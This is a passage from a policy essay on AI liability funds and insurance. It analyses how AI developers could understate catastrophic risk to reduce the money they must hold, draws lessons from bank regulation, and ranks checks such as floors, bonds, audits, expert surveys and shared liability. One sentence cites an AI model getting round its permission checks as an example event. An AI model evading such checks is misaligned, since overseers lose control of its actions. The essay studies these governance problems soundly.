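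An AI developer would have even more freedom, since no standard method exists for assessing its risk. It could reduce the amount it must hold by replacing human experts with language models, which gave lower damage estimates in Murray and colleagues' study, and could plausibly say it did so to save time. It could also put its most optimistic staff in charge of the assessment. They would believe their own numbers, so an investigator would find no hidden estimate.

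Private insurers wouldn't necessarily prevent this. Trout notes that critics of regulation by insurance have found insurers encouraging policyholders to avoid liability by checking boxes or hiding information. Insurers expect to pay less in claims when there are fewer accidents, but also when courts have less evidence to use against their customers.

Among developers with equally dangerous models, the most candid would pay the most. If one reports the middle risk level and another reports the lowest, the candid developer pays an extra $640 million a year, which its rival can spend on chips or lower prices. A regulator that suspected widespread understatement might double everyone's required amount. The candid developer's requirement would then rise from $10 billion to $20 billion and its rival's from $2 billion to $4 billion, widening the gap from $8 billion to $16 billion.

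### When the truth is cheaper

Understating risk gives a developer a certain saving now in return for a possible penalty later. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The strategic under-reporting of bank risk*, compare a bank's decision to the economics of crime, in which an offender weighs the gain against the chance and size of the punishment. Let S be the yearly saving from understating, d the chance each year that someone catches the developer, and F the penalty. A developer that cares only about money will report truthfully if

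S ≤ d × F

In the example, S is $640 million. If audits and whistleblowers give the regulator a 10% chance each year of discovering the lie, the penalty must exceed $6.4 billion. If only the disaster would expose the lie, and the disaster has a 0.1% chance of happening each year, the penalty must exceed $640 billion.

The $50 billion developer could pay a $6.4 billion fine, but lawmakers would have to authorise a penalty 6,400 times the maximum for a single violation of California's act. It couldn't pay a $640 billion fine, and the disaster might already have bankrupted it. Since it can't lose more than $50 billion, no fine can make honest reporting cheaper than under-reporting unless the yearly chance of detection is at least 1.28%. A fine after a disaster would also leave less money for the victims unless the law ranked it behind their claims.

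Making the developer repay what it saved would not be enough to deter underreporting. If it used the model for three years, the total chance of detection would be about 27%. It would break even if caught and keep $1.92 billion otherwise.

Small understatements can be harder to deter than large ones. Suppose the regulator used a sliding scale instead of tiers, and the developer understated its risk enough to reduce its required funds from $10 billion to $9 billion. It would save only $80 million a year, but the understatement might look like an ordinary difference of opinion. If the chance of detection fell to 0.5%, the penalty would have to exceed $16 billion to deter it.

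For the largest developers, a fall in the share price might deter lying better than a fine. If a company valued at $2 trillion lost 5% of its value when a lie was discovered, its owners would lose $100 billion. A 1% yearly chance of that loss would outweigh the $640 million saving. The owners of a $50 billion developer would lose only $2.5 billion from the same 5% fall, so the yearly chance of detection would have to be about 26% to match the saving.

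The developer also has to believe that the government will impose the penalty. The Federal Reserve said banks would need to be reasonably certain of this, but it still wanted the power to suspend penalties during a market crisis. A government might hesitate to impose a ruinous fine on an AI developer if hospitals or the armed forces relied on its models. If developers expected the government to impose the fine only half the time, the fine in the 10% case would have to double to $12.8 billion.

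Some developers would report honestly whatever it cost them, and some employees would refuse to sign a false assessment. The condition matters for the others, and a regulator may not be able to identify them.

### How regulators test banks' figures

Bank supervisors can check some risk estimates against later losses. Under the trading rules that Begley and colleagues studied, a bank regularly estimated its value-at-risk, the loss that its trading positions had only a 1% chance of exceeding in a day. Supervisors counted how often actual losses exceeded this estimate, a check known as backtesting. A bank with an accurate model should see two or three such breaches in a year of about 250 trading days.

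The number of breaches in a year affected how much capital the bank needed. With four or fewer, it needed three times its ten-day value-at-risk. The multiplier rose from the fifth breach and reached four at the tenth. If a bank's ten-day value-at-risk was $100 million, its requirement would rise with more breaches from $300 million to as much as $400 million.

Even with 250 observations a year, a bank could understate its risk without being detected. If its losses exceeded its estimate on 2% of days, twice as often as it claimed, it would have about a 44% chance of recording fewer than five breaches that year. The Federal Reserve acknowledged in 1995 that such tests had little power to detect substantial underestimates.

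Begley and colleagues found that large banks' estimates became less reliable when capital was scarce. Between 2002 and 2013, a fall of one standard deviation in a bank's equity was associated with 1.17 more breaches in the next quarter, compared with an average of 0.54. Banks that had just crossed the five-breach line had almost five times as many breaches in the next quarter as banks just below it. Begley and colleagues argue that these banks had less to lose because they already bore much of the burden of closer supervision. An AI developer short of cash would have a similar reason to save money now and risk a penalty later.

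A different scheme would have let banks choose their own capital requirement. Kupiec and O'Brien (1997) modelled this proposal in *The Pre-Commitment Approach*. A bank would state in advance how much capital it needed for trading, and would face a known penalty if its losses over the following period, perhaps a quarter, exceeded that amount. For the penalty, the Federal Reserve suggested fines, higher capital requirements or limits on trading.

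In a simplified version, the bank commits K dollars, each dollar costs it c, and it pays a fine of f for every dollar of loss above K. Committing one more dollar costs c for certain and saves f if the loss L turns out to be larger than K. The bank therefore keeps adding capital until

c = f × P(L > K)

Suppose capital costs 2% a quarter, and the regulator wants losses to exceed the bank's commitment in only 1% of quarters. If the fine is $2 per dollar of excess loss, the bank's cheapest choice is a commitment that meets this target. The regulator doesn't need to know anything about the bank's trades, because the bank uses its own knowledge to choose its commitment.

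But the regulator does need to know the bank's cost of capital. If the true cost were 4% a quarter, the same fine would lead the bank to choose a sum that its losses exceed in 2% of quarters. Parkinson (1998), a Federal Reserve official, called this kind of mismatch the fundamental problem in *Commentary*. The right penalty depends on each bank's cost of capital and investment opportunities, and regulators can't observe either well enough. Parkinson added that a weak bank may not care about a fine it would be too insolvent to pay.

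Ten large banks tried precommitment for four quarters from October 1996, assuming that the only penalty would be public disclosure. None lost more than it had committed. *Pilot Exercise* (Considine 1998) reported the banks' conclusion that precommitment was a viable alternative to the existing rule. The banks generally committed well below what that rule would have required.

Considine, president of the New York Clearing House, the banking association that organised the pilot, said in American Banker's *In Focus* after the first quarter that the banks had been conservative because they didn't want their peers or regulators to know they had used up their capital. That is some evidence that concern for reputation makes banks more cautious. But Parkinson pointed out that none of the banks had a losing quarter, so a bank that committed nothing would also have passed. The results included fees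 and dealing margins from customers, which made a losing quarter less likely.

By 1998 the Basel Committee was not actively considering precommitment, and regulators continued to rely on internal models and backtesting. Parkinson proposed a compromise in which a bank could commit less than the model rule required, subject to a minimum. If its losses exceeded the commitment, it would return to the stricter rule for an extended period.

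### Why these tests don't work for catastrophes

Backtesting an AI developer's estimate of catastrophic risk would take centuries. Suppose a developer reports a 0.1% yearly risk, and the regulator suspects that the true figure is 1%. A year without a disaster is very likely in either case, with a probability of 99.9% or 99%. After n such years, the evidence favours the developer's figure by a factor of

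(0.999 / 0.99)ⁿ

If the regulator starts out thinking the two figures are equally likely, the odds in favour of the developer's figure are only about 1.1 to 1 after ten disaster-free years, and take about 330 such years to reach 20 to 1. A trading desk would produce 330 daily results in about sixteen months. The AI developer would replace its models many times before the regulator learned much about any of them.

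An early disaster would not prove that the developer had lied about its risk either. A disaster is ten times as likely at a 1% risk as at 0.1%, so if the two risks had seemed equally likely beforehand, a disaster in the first year would make the odds 10 to 1 that the developer had lied. The developer could still say that it had been unlucky. Even the $640 billion penalty is therefore too low, because it was calculated as if a disaster would prove the lie.

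Pooling the records of five developers would cut the wait to about 66 years. But the combined record would test their average risk, so one developer could understate its risk while the others reported accurately.

A regulator could instead backtest a developer's estimates for smaller, more frequent events, such as a model getting round its permission checks. This would catch a developer that misreported how often those events happen. It wouldn't test the developer's estimate of how often one of them leads to a catastrophe, which may be the most uncertain number in the assessment.

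Under precommitment, the regulator doesn't have to estimate the risk, but the developer must be able to pay the penalty. Suppose the regulator wants losses to exceed the developer's commitment in only one year in a thousand. If holding the funds costs the developer 8% a year, the fine would have to be $80 for each dollar of excess loss. A developer that committed $10 billion and caused $20 billion of harm would owe a fine of $800 billion.

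The $50 billion developer would have at most $30 billion left after compensating the victims, even if the accident didn't damage its business. Committing nothing instead of the full $20 billion would save it $1.6 billion a year. It would commit the money to avoid losing its last $30 billion only if it thought the yearly chance of an accident was above about 5%. The regulator wanted it to commit the money at a yearly chance of 0.1%.

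### What German banks reported

German banks gave lower estimates of risk when those estimates affected how much capital they had to hold. From 2007, they could use internal models to calculate this capital, but supervisors approved the models one group of loans at a time, so for several years a bank's estimates affected its capital for some loans and not for others. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The limits of model-based regulation*, compared how 45 banks that adopted the models estimated the chance that the same company would default within a year. The estimates were 22% to 29% lower where they affected capital. Losses on those loans were similar or higher, and so were the interest rates, which suggests that the banks knew about the risk. The understatement was largest for the safest-looking borrowers, where a small cut in the estimate saved the most capital, and at banks with less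 capital. By a rough calculation, using actual default rates would have raised the required capital by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

This is good evidence against the idea that attaching money to a risk estimate leads to more honest reporting. But the banks had a reason to make their other estimates look accurate, because supervisors used them when deciding whether to approve a model. An AI developer might likewise report carefully until the regulator had accepted its method, and less carefully afterwards.

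Behn and colleagues do not accuse the banks of fraud, but discuss a more innocent explanation for part of the gap. The bank with the most optimistic view of a borrower is the most likely to win the loan, so risk estimates for new loans tend to be too low even if every bank believes its own. Similarly, the AI developer most optimistic about the safety of a new kind of model may be the first to release one. Reports on released models would then understate the risk on average, even if no developer lied. The interest rates suggest that this does not fully explain the gap at the German banks.

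Supervisors missed the problem even though they approved the models and required the banks to validate them every year. Behn and colleagues suggest this was because supervisors checked hundreds of models one at a time and couldn't see the interest rates.

Behn and colleagues doubt that having the regulator supply the risk model would have solved the problem for banks, because banks would have adapted their behaviour to whatever the supervisor measured. Similarly, an AI developer could train its systems to do well on the regulator's tests without making them safer elsewhere.

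### Honesty and care are different

A charge on reported risk can make developers less honest, because understating the risk reduces the funds they must hold. It can still make them more careful, because they have a reason to avoid losing the funds they do hold.

Suppose the developer with a 1% yearly chance of causing $500 billion of harm could halve that chance with a measure costing $255 million a year. With $50 billion at stake, the owners would save $250 million a year in expected losses, so they decline the measure. Now suppose the rule makes them raise new money for an escrow fund. If they report the risk truthfully and raise $10 billion, the measure saves them $300 million a year. If they understate the risk and raise only $2 billion, it saves them $260 million, so they still buy it. Understating the risk leaves them less careful than a truthful report would, since they would reject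 an equally effective measure costing $290 million, but more careful than they would be with no fund.

A charge on reported risk makes developers more honest only if the money in the fund belongs to their shareholders, not to an insurer that can't check the assessment. The less a regulator trusts a developer's reports, the more of the fund it should require from that developer's shareholders.

False reports can also make a developer less careful if its own staff rely on them. The German banks seem to have set interest rates using a more accurate view of their borrowers than the one they reported, but an AI developer's engineers may have only the official assessment when they decide which safeguards a model needs. If managers have pushed the rating down to save $640 million a year, the engineers may leave out safeguards that a candid rating would have justified. The developer could keep a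 second, candid assessment for internal use, but an investigator who found it could use it to prove that the developer had lied.

Requiring every developer to hold the same amount, whatever risk it reported, would remove the reason to understate risk while still keeping the owners' money at stake. It would also remove the saving in carrying cost that made the $1 billion safety programme worthwhile in the first example.

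## Add checks so that understating risk does not pay

A regulator that wants to keep some reward for reducing risk can reduce how much a developer saves by filing a false report, make false reports more likely to be detected, or get the risk estimate from someone other than the developer.

### Set a floor

In the tier example, reporting the lowest level instead of the middle one cut a developer's required amount from $10 billion to $2 billion and saved it $640 million a year. If every developer had to hold at least $5 billion, the same lie would save $400 million a year. With a 10% yearly chance of detection, the fine needed to deter it would fall from $6.4 billion to $4 billion.

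Blum (2008), in *Why 'Basel II' may need a leverage ratio restriction*, modelled banks whose required capital depends on the risk they report. He found that supervisors with only a limited ability to identify or punish dishonest banks may need to add a leverage ratio to get truthful reports. One reason is that limited liability lets shareholders walk away from a failed bank and leave the remaining losses to others. That right is worth less to them when they have more of their own money in the bank, so a minimum amount of capital makes hidden risk less attractive. The other reason is that supervisors can take more from a bank with more capital if they discover that it lied.

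For an AI developer, both effects depend on shareholders putting in new money. If they added $5 billion to a $50 billion developer, a regulator could take up to $55 billion. A fine could then deter the lie if the yearly chance of detection were at least about 0.73%, down from 1.28%. Most of that drop comes from the smaller saving, which alone would lower the figure to 0.8%.

However, a floor applies equally to real and false reductions in risk. A developer that made its model safer and moved it from the middle level to the lowest would also save only $400 million. It might turn down a safety measure costing $500 million a year that it would have bought without the floor. A developer that was at the lowest level all along would pay an extra $240 million a year.

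The Basel Committee's output floor, agreed in 2017, preserves more of the reward for reducing risk than a leverage ratio does. A bank that uses internal models must also calculate its risk-weighted assets with the regulator's standard method, and the total it uses can't be less than 72.5% of the standard result. Suppose the standard method gives $100 billion and the bank's own model gives $50 billion. At a ratio of 8%, the bank would need $4 billion of capital under its own model, but the floor raises this to $5.8 billion. If the bank switches to loans with lower standard risk weights, its floor falls, whereas the capital required by a leverage ratio would stay the same.

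An AI regulator could similarly set a default amount for each model based on facts the regulator can check, such as whether the model can act on outside computers and whether anyone can download its weights. The developer's own assessment could then lower that amount by at most 27.5%. If the default were $10 billion, the developer would have to hold at least $7.25 billion, and a false report could save it at most $220 million a year.

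The defaults would need to be roughly right, because developers would have a reason to build whatever the regulator's table underrated, as banks did with mortgage securities before 2008. But a floor limits the gain from lying even if nobody detects the lie, which is a large advantage when the event that might expose it is so rare.

### Audit the developers that report low risk

Prescott (2004), in *Auditing and Bank Capital Regulation*, concluded that auditors should concentrate on the banks that report the least risk, because those hold the least capital. A low report could come from a safe bank or from a risky one trying to save money, whereas a high report hardly needs checking because a bank has nothing to gain by exaggerating its risk. The same reasoning suggests that a regulator with few auditors should send them to the AI developers that report the least danger.

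Suppose the penalty for a false report is $10 billion and an audit always reveals the truth. A developer at the highest risk level must hold $20 billion, which costs it $1.6 billion a year. Reporting the middle level would save it $800 million a year, and reporting the lowest would save it $1.44 billion. The regulator could deter both lies by auditing a random 8% of the developers that report the middle level and 14.4% of those that report the lowest. It would not need to audit developers that report the highest level.

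There are few frontier developers, so a regulator could probably audit all of them every year, but an audit might miss a false report. If auditors recognise only one false report in ten, then even with every developer audited, the $10 billion penalty would not deter a developer from reporting the lowest level instead of the highest. The penalty would have to rise to $14.4 billion. The regulator could still use Prescott's result to decide where to send its best auditors and how to divide their time.

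Auditors can't check tiny probabilities, so a regulator could make audits more useful by tying each risk level to facts that auditors can check. For example, a developer might qualify for the lowest level only if skilled outsiders with full access had tried for a month to defeat its safeguards and failed.

Prescott's approach also gives the safest developers the most inspections, which takes away part of their reward. The regulator could limit this by paying for the audits. Frequent audits might also lead developers to keep fewer records or ask their staff fewer awkward questions. The rule would therefore have to list the tests a developer must run and the records it must keep.

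### Start from the worst case

When a charge is based on reported risk, the regulator usually has to show that a low estimate is wrong. In *A Flexible Assurance Bonding System for Improved Environmental Management* (1990), Costanza and Perrings proposed putting that burden on the firm. A firm starting an activity with uncertain effects would post a bond equal to the best current estimate of the largest damage it might cause. The money would earn interest in escrow, and the authority would return part of it when the firm showed that the worst case was smaller than feared or had not happened. If damage did occur, the bond would pay for repairs and compensation.

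Suppose a regulator thinks the worst payable accident from a new model would cost $20 billion. The developer posts $20 billion, at a carrying cost of $1.6 billion a year. It then spends $300 million on a study showing that the model can't reach the control systems of power grids. The regulator lowers its estimate to $8 billion and returns $12 billion, which saves the developer $960 million a year. The study pays for itself in about four months. Under the tier table, a developer might have avoided the study for fear of the results.

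The developer could still choose which evidence to show. If a dangerous model has a 10% chance of passing a safety test by luck, a developer that runs ten independent tests has about a 65% chance of getting at least one pass. Medical researchers face a similar temptation, and many must register a trial before it starts so that they can't hide a bad result. Requiring developers to register safety tests before running them would work the same way.

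It is hard to decide when to return a developer's money because disasters are rare. A mining company can recover its bond once inspectors see that it has restored the land, but a year without an AI catastrophe is almost no evidence of safety. A regulator that returned money for quiet years would soon hold very little. It could learn more from evidence about how much damage a model could do, such as which systems the model can reach and how quickly the developer can shut it down. A developer that has released its model's weights can't offer much such evidence and might have to leave its bond in place for years.

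Officials have a reason to refuse even deserved refunds, because they will be blamed if they approve a $12 billion refund a month before an accident and are unlikely to be blamed for refusing one. If developers expect a refusal, they have little reason to pay for the study. Deadlines for decisions and appeals to an independent panel would help.

### Make someone else pay for a wrong estimate

Audits and refundable bonds both require officials who can judge an AI developer's evidence. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) would leave that judgement to insurers. He mainly argues against a rival plan to license private organisations that certify developers' safety. Developers would usually choose and pay these organisations, so a strict one would lose business to a lenient one. Weil compares them to the credit-rating agencies that competed to approve risky securities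 before 2008.

Insurers, by contrast, have an incentive to price risk accurately, because they lose money on claims if the premium is too low and lose the developer's business if it is too high. Their money is at risk for as long as the policy runs, so they also have a reason to keep monitoring the developer and to require it to fix problems as a condition of cover. The government would set the minimum amount of cover and check that insurers could pay claims, which takes less knowledge of AI than checking the models.

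Weil's precedent is Underwriters Laboratories, which began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers. The insurers wanted honest tests of new electrical equipment because they paid when buildings burned down. Manufacturers now pay for the tests. Weil thinks this still works because the people who buy a product are usually the people it could injure, so they want it tested properly. But an AI system that attacks a power grid would mostly harm people who had never bought anything from its developer.

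An insurer could start offering coverage without a history of losses. Weil suggests basing premiums on the computing power used in training, safety test results and how widely the developer deploys the model. Insurers would charge extra for whatever they couldn't assess, so a developer could lower its premium by letting outsiders see more. A major new training run or a release of weights would lead the insurer to reconsider the price.

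Weil concedes that extreme risks are unlikely to affect the premium, because insurers can be judgment-proof too. Suppose an insurer with $20 billion of capital covers a developer that has a 0.1% yearly chance of causing $500 billion of harm. The expected harm is $500 million a year, but the insurer can lose no more than $20 billion, so its expected loss is $20 million. For such risks, Weil would require insurers to disclose their assessments, make them liable for false ones and keep direct public oversight. But a regulator would find it as hard to prove an insurer's 0.1% estimate false as a developer's.

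Even an insurer that could pay the whole loss may not be careful if a claim is unlikely to come soon. Suppose a $20 billion accident has a 0.2% chance of happening each year, but an insurer assumes 0.1%. It could charge $20 million a year instead of $40 million, win the developer's business, and have about an 82% chance of going a century without a claim. Trout raises a similar concern about harms that take decades to appear. Underwriters may underprice coverage to win business now and leave their successors to deal with the claims.

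### When insurers reduce harm

Insurance weakens the customer's reason to be careful, so it can reduce harm only if the insurer's efforts more than make up for this. In a 2025 article, Trout examines when that is likely. (His employer sells AI insurance but did not fund the research.) Insurers can help most where customers would take too little care without insurance, as judgment-proof developers would. How much insurers do depends partly on the customer, since checking a few large companies costs less than checking thousands of small ones. Trout finds that specialised insurers and mutuals tend to do better than general insurers, and that insurers do more when the possible losses are very large.

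Insurers can also save money by helping customers hide carelessness. Strict liability makes hiding it less useful, so preventing accidents becomes a better investment.

These findings led Trout to recommend a narrow insurance mandate. It would apply only to a few frontier developers and cover only named catastrophes, with a limit of about $2 billion or more. Insurers couldn't exclude failures of critical infrastructure or harm from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. He contrasts this with a broad mandate that has limits of about $100 million and permits many exclusions. Under the broad mandate, insurers could sell cover cheaply, wait for claims and adjust their prices later. Under the narrow one, they could lose billions on a single policy, so waiting would be too dangerous and they would have to study the risk first.

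Trout's ban on pure captives also helps ensure that outsiders check developers' risk assessments. A captive can't easily refuse to cover its parent company or demand expensive repairs from it. It also has less reason than an ordinary insurer to worry that a weak financial rating will drive customers away, because its only customer is its owner. Large technology companies such as Google and Microsoft already have captives. Without the ban, they could use these to meet the mandate with no outsider testing their estimates.

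### What happened in cyber insurance

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, doubt that insurers can do the job, given their record with a similar one. Insurers have sold cover against hacking for more than two decades, which Schwarcz and Wolff argue has done little to make customers more secure.

Companies did not have to report most cyberattacks, so insurers didn't know how often attacks happened or what they cost. To judge a customer's security, insurers relied on long questionnaires. A company might have to state whether it used multi-factor authentication, which requires more than a password to log in, but often not whether it had set the system up properly. Insurers based most premiums on a company's revenue or industry, and a company that improved its security often got no discount. Customers and brokers resisted closer inspection,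 and an insurer that insisted on it risked losing them to a competitor.

Insurers also failed to learn as much as they could from attacks. The lawyers they provided to oversee investigations sometimes didn't want anyone to record which safeguards had failed, because victims might use the record in court. That made it harder to work out which safeguards to require. In 2019 and 2020 a surge in ransomware, in which attackers lock up a company's data and demand payment, caught insurers by surprise, and they doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

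Trout (2026) replies in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that cyber insurers have recently improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously instead of relying only on yearly questionnaires, and they have agreed on some safeguards that customers must have. He also argues that a crude premium is better than none, because one that rises with the scale of a developer's business at least discourages the developer from expanding a dangerous activity too fast.

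In his 2025 article, Trout adds that cyber insurance has mostly been profitable. In 2017 two large attacks, WannaCry and NotPetya, together cost insurers about $3 billion, yet insurers paid out only 32.4% of that year's premiums. He attributes the bad years of 2020 and 2021 largely to the pandemic, which gave hackers new opportunities as people began working from home.

An insurer can be profitable, however, without being able to recognise a dangerous customer. Suppose two developers have the same revenue, but one has an expected loss of $10 million a year and the other $90 million. An insurer that charges each $60 million a year will make a profit. But that premium would give neither developer a reason to be safer, and the dangerous one could go on understating its risk without paying more. Trout acknowledges that the industry's overall results are weak evidence of how well it prices individual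 customers. Checking developers' assessments depends on individual pricing, and Schwarcz and Wolff have the stronger evidence on that.

Nuclear insurance gives Trout's argument more support. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool that covers US reactors, inspects each plant and can add a surcharge to its premium. Its ratings correlate with those of the public regulator and the industry's own inspectors. Trout also cites a 1981 study of nuclear premiums, which calculated that insurers were assuming one serious accident every 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). A government report had estimated one every 20,000. A 1992 review of actual accidents found the insurers' figure more accurate.

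That is impressive for a risk with so little data, but the figure was easier to test than an estimate of AI catastrophe risk. At one accident every 400 reactor-years, a fleet of 100 reactors would average one every four years. Five AI developers, each with a 0.1% yearly risk of catastrophe, would together average one catastrophe every 200 years.

Insurers are also much worse at pricing dangers they haven't thought about. Life insurers, who plan for epidemics, came through COVID-19 fairly well, but business interruption insurers lost heavily because they hadn't foreseen long lockdowns. Trout therefore proposes that AI insurers regularly search for new threats, perhaps with the government. This would help more with dangers that people could imagine but had neglected than with ones nobody had considered.

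### Pay experts to be honest

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposed that the government insure the risks that private insurers can't. Developers would pay a fee for each large training run, based on how risky experts thought the run was. The government would estimate the cost of each kind of disaster, and a regular survey would supply the probabilities. Most respondents would be independent experts, but developers would also have to take part. Trout wanted a better method than the one the United States used for government cover of nuclear plants, which based the fee on a plant's maximum power output. Operators could not lower that fee by running a plant more safely.

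Since disasters are so rare, nobody can pay the experts according to whose estimate turned out to be right. Trout would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that Prelec published in 2004. Each expert answers a question and also predicts how the other experts will answer it. The method then rewards answers that are more common than the experts predicted. In simplified form:

score for an answer = log (share of experts who gave it / average predicted share)

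Suppose the survey asks 100 experts whether a model has more than a 0.1% yearly chance of causing a $20 billion accident. Sixty of them have noticed a warning sign in its test results and answer yes. They predict that 50% of the experts will say yes. The other forty noticed nothing, answer no, and predict that 33% will say yes. The average prediction is about 43%, but 60% actually say yes. Each yes therefore scores log(0.60/0.43), or about 0.33, while each no scores log(0.40/0.57), or about −0.35. (The natural logarithm is used here. Prelec's version takes a geometric average of the predictions and adds a second score for predicting well.)

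The method works because people tend to treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think. An expert who has noticed the warning sign expects many others to have noticed it too, and expects those who missed it to predict too few yes answers. So the expert expects yes to be surprisingly common and does best by saying yes. An expert who noticed nothing expects the opposite and does best by saying no. This holds only if experts believe most others are answering honestly. Trout would also ban respondents from polling each other beforehand, since their predictions would then come from the poll instead of what they know about the model.

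A developer has another reason to lie because it pays the fee. Suppose 100 respondents, including the developer, all believe the yearly risk is 0.2%, and the fee is the average estimate multiplied by the $20 billion loss, or $40 million. If the developer reported zero instead, the average would fall to 0.198% and its fee would fall by $400,000. Trout's first remedy is to increase the payments for good scores until the developer would expect to lose more in payments by lying than it would save on the fee, which is $400,000 in this example.

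His other remedy is to leave a developer's answer out when calculating its own fee. The developer then can't lower its fee by lying, and understating a rival's risk would only help the rival. But it could gain by exaggerating a rival's risk. If one of the 100 respondents said that a rival was certain to cause a disaster, the average would rise from 0.2% to about 1.2%, and the rival's fee would rise from $40 million to about $240 million. Using the median estimate would prevent a single respondent from doing this.

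Developers could still agree to report low risks for one another. Trout thinks each would be tempted to break the agreement, because breaking it would raise its competitors' fees. He would also fine colluders heavily and reward whistleblowers. If only five of the 100 respondents were developers, they couldn't move the median far even if they all kept to the agreement. But independent experts who hoped to work for a developer might also report low risks.

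A deeper weakness of the survey is that honest experts can be wrong. If the developer hasn't shown outsiders its worst test results, they may sincerely report a low risk and receive a good score for it. Outsiders would need to see the same evidence as the developer's staff to avoid this mistake. Trout argues that developers could reveal what their private information implies about risk without revealing the information itself, but that relies on the developers' answers, which the regulator has most reason to doubt. He says that the available studies of the method agree with the theory but that more tests are needed.

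### Make rivals pay

A developer's competitors may understand its systems better than any regulator or outside expert. Friedman wants to give them a reason to use that knowledge. Under his proposal for shared residual liability, the other frontier developers would have to pay any damages that the responsible developer could not.

Suppose five developers are worth $50 billion each, and one has a 1% yearly chance of causing $200 billion of harm. After an accident, that developer would pay its $50 billion, and if the other four split the remaining $150 billion equally, each would owe $37.5 billion. Each of the four therefore has an expected loss of $375 million a year, and together they would gain up to $1.5 billion a year by eliminating the risk. They could fund joint safety research, share tools that make models safer, or agree on standards and outside audits. They might also set up a mutual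 insurer that charged riskier members more.

Under Friedman's default, the responsible developer must run out of money before the others pay anything, so the scheme wouldn't protect it from its own mistakes. He would consider exceptions if the developer's collapse could make matters worse, for instance by letting a less careful company buy its technology. In those cases, the others' payments could be loans to the developer.

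One objection is that cooperation on safety could turn into collusion. Developers that meet to set safety standards might also agree to release products more slowly, keep prices high or adopt standards that newcomers couldn't afford to meet. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would probably be legal under existing competition law, but he suggests an explicit exemption to remove any doubt. It would have to be narrow, and officials would need to be able to see what the developers had agreed.

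Rivals might also help each other hide problems. Trout describes how the owner of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant sued the plant's manufacturer after the 1979 accident, and damaging information about both companies began to come out. Other plant owners, worried about the industry's reputation, pressed them to settle, and the case ended abruptly. Friedman's scheme would give AI developers a financial reason to do the same, because a court finding against one of them could cost them all money. Requiring developers to report rivals' known dangers to the regulator would partly counter this.

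Careful developers would also have good reason to object to paying for a competitor's recklessness. In the example, each would lose three quarters of its value. If one of them couldn't pay, the other three could owe as much as $50 billion each, which would take everything they had. If a company worth only $1 billion caused the same accident, its rivals would owe even more, a total of $199 billion.

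Friedman would soften this by giving riskier developers a larger share of the bill, using a formula based on computing power, model size and AI revenue. But those figures mostly measure how big a developer is, so two developers of the same size would owe the same amount even if one had much better safeguards. If the formula used reported risk instead, a developer that understated its risk would shift part of the bill to its rivals, giving them a reason to expose it. But if every developer understated its risk by half, their shares would stay the same and none would have a reason to complain.

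The scheme also needs courts that hold developers liable, as Friedman acknowledges. The nuclear industry's history suggests that the prospect of a shared bill may not be enough. US reactor owners have had to share the cost of a major accident since 1975, but according to Trout they did not create a mutual or an effective self-policing body until after Three Mile Island, when they also began paying premiums in advance. Since then, the industry's inspectors have visited plants, and their findings have influenced the mutual's premiums. If AI developers behave similarly, a yearly payment that rises when a rival becomes more dangerous would probably get their attention sooner than a possible future bill.

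### Which checks work before the first disaster

A regulator would need these checks most in the years before any AI catastrophe, when there are no losses to show whose estimates were wrong. The table ranks the checks by how well they would probably work in those years.

| Rank | Check | What it needs | Main weakness before a disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Floor | A reasonable minimum or default amount | Smaller reward for real safety |
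| 2 | Bond that starts at the worst case | A credible estimate of the largest payable loss, and firm rules for refunds | Little evidence can justify a refund based on low probability |
| 3 | Audits aimed at low reports | Full access and large penalties | Auditors can check facts but not tiny probabilities |
| 4 | Expert survey | Independent experts who see the developer's evidence | Honest experts may all be wrong |
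| 5 | Insurer | Enough capital, and no pure captives | Underpricing may go unpunished for decades |
| 6 | Shared liability | Courts that award damages, and rivals that can pay | Rivals may ignore the danger or help hide it |

A floor ranks first because it works even if the regulator never catches a developer understating its risk. The worst-case bond is a close second, since a developer that provides no evidence keeps paying the full carrying cost. It ranks below the floor because officials must decide what counts as evidence, and they could repeatedly get this wrong without finding out. Audits rank above the Bayesian Truth Serum survey mainly because supervisors have long experience with audits, while nobody appears to have used the survey to set a charge of this size.

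The bottom of the ranking could change. An insurer that had paid for several smaller AI accidents would know more about which developers were careless, and rival developers that had shared one large bill would watch each other more closely. A regulator could produce some of these effects sooner by making insurers cover smaller losses too and by having developers pay into a common fund from the start.

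## Work out what size can be carried

A floor protects the public only up to the sum it requires, so a regulator has to decide how many billions to require. That depends on how much a disaster would cost, how much insurers and investors would put up, and how much the developers have. Some of these sums are thousands of times larger than others.

### What disasters cost

The most expensive cyberattack on record is probably NotPetya, malicious software that spread from Ukraine through company networks around the world in 2017. The White House estimated the damage at about $10 billion. The $20 billion accident in the earlier examples would do about twice as much damage.

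Insurers also plan for much larger losses. In 2023 Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, published a scenario in which hackers disrupt the systems that move payments between banks, costing the world economy $3.5 trillion over five years. Trout and colleagues warn that an AI catastrophe with only about $100 billion of direct damage could reduce economic output by several trillion dollars. Insurers would cause part of that loss if they suddenly withdrew cover, as they did for terrorism after the September 2001 attacks, when construction projects stalled and aircraft stayed on the ground.

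The $16 trillion estimate of the coronavirus pandemic's cost to the United States comes from the economists Cutler and Summers, who published it in 2020. Slightly less than half of it is lost output. The rest is the value they placed on early deaths, lasting illness and poorer mental health.

A fund wouldn't have to match these totals, because courts would not award damages for most of the losses. US courts usually reject claims for purely financial loss from people who suffered no injury or property damage. If card payments fail and a restaurant loses a week's trade, it normally can't sue whoever broke the payment system. But if courts awarded even 3% of the Lloyd's figure, damages would come to $105 billion.

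### What insurers and investors would put up

The insurable layer is the range of losses that private capital can pay. It is large for natural disasters. Investors held roughly $60 billion in catastrophe bonds at the end of 2025, and reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, had about $750 billion of capital by brokers' estimates. Most of that money already covers hurricanes, earthquakes and other familiar dangers. If reinsurers risked 1% of their capital on AI catastrophes, they would supply $7.5 billion.

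Cyber risk is a closer guide to how investors treat a new danger. The first four cyber catastrophe bonds offered to a broad market raised a total of about $415 million in late 2023, long after insurers began selling cyber cover.

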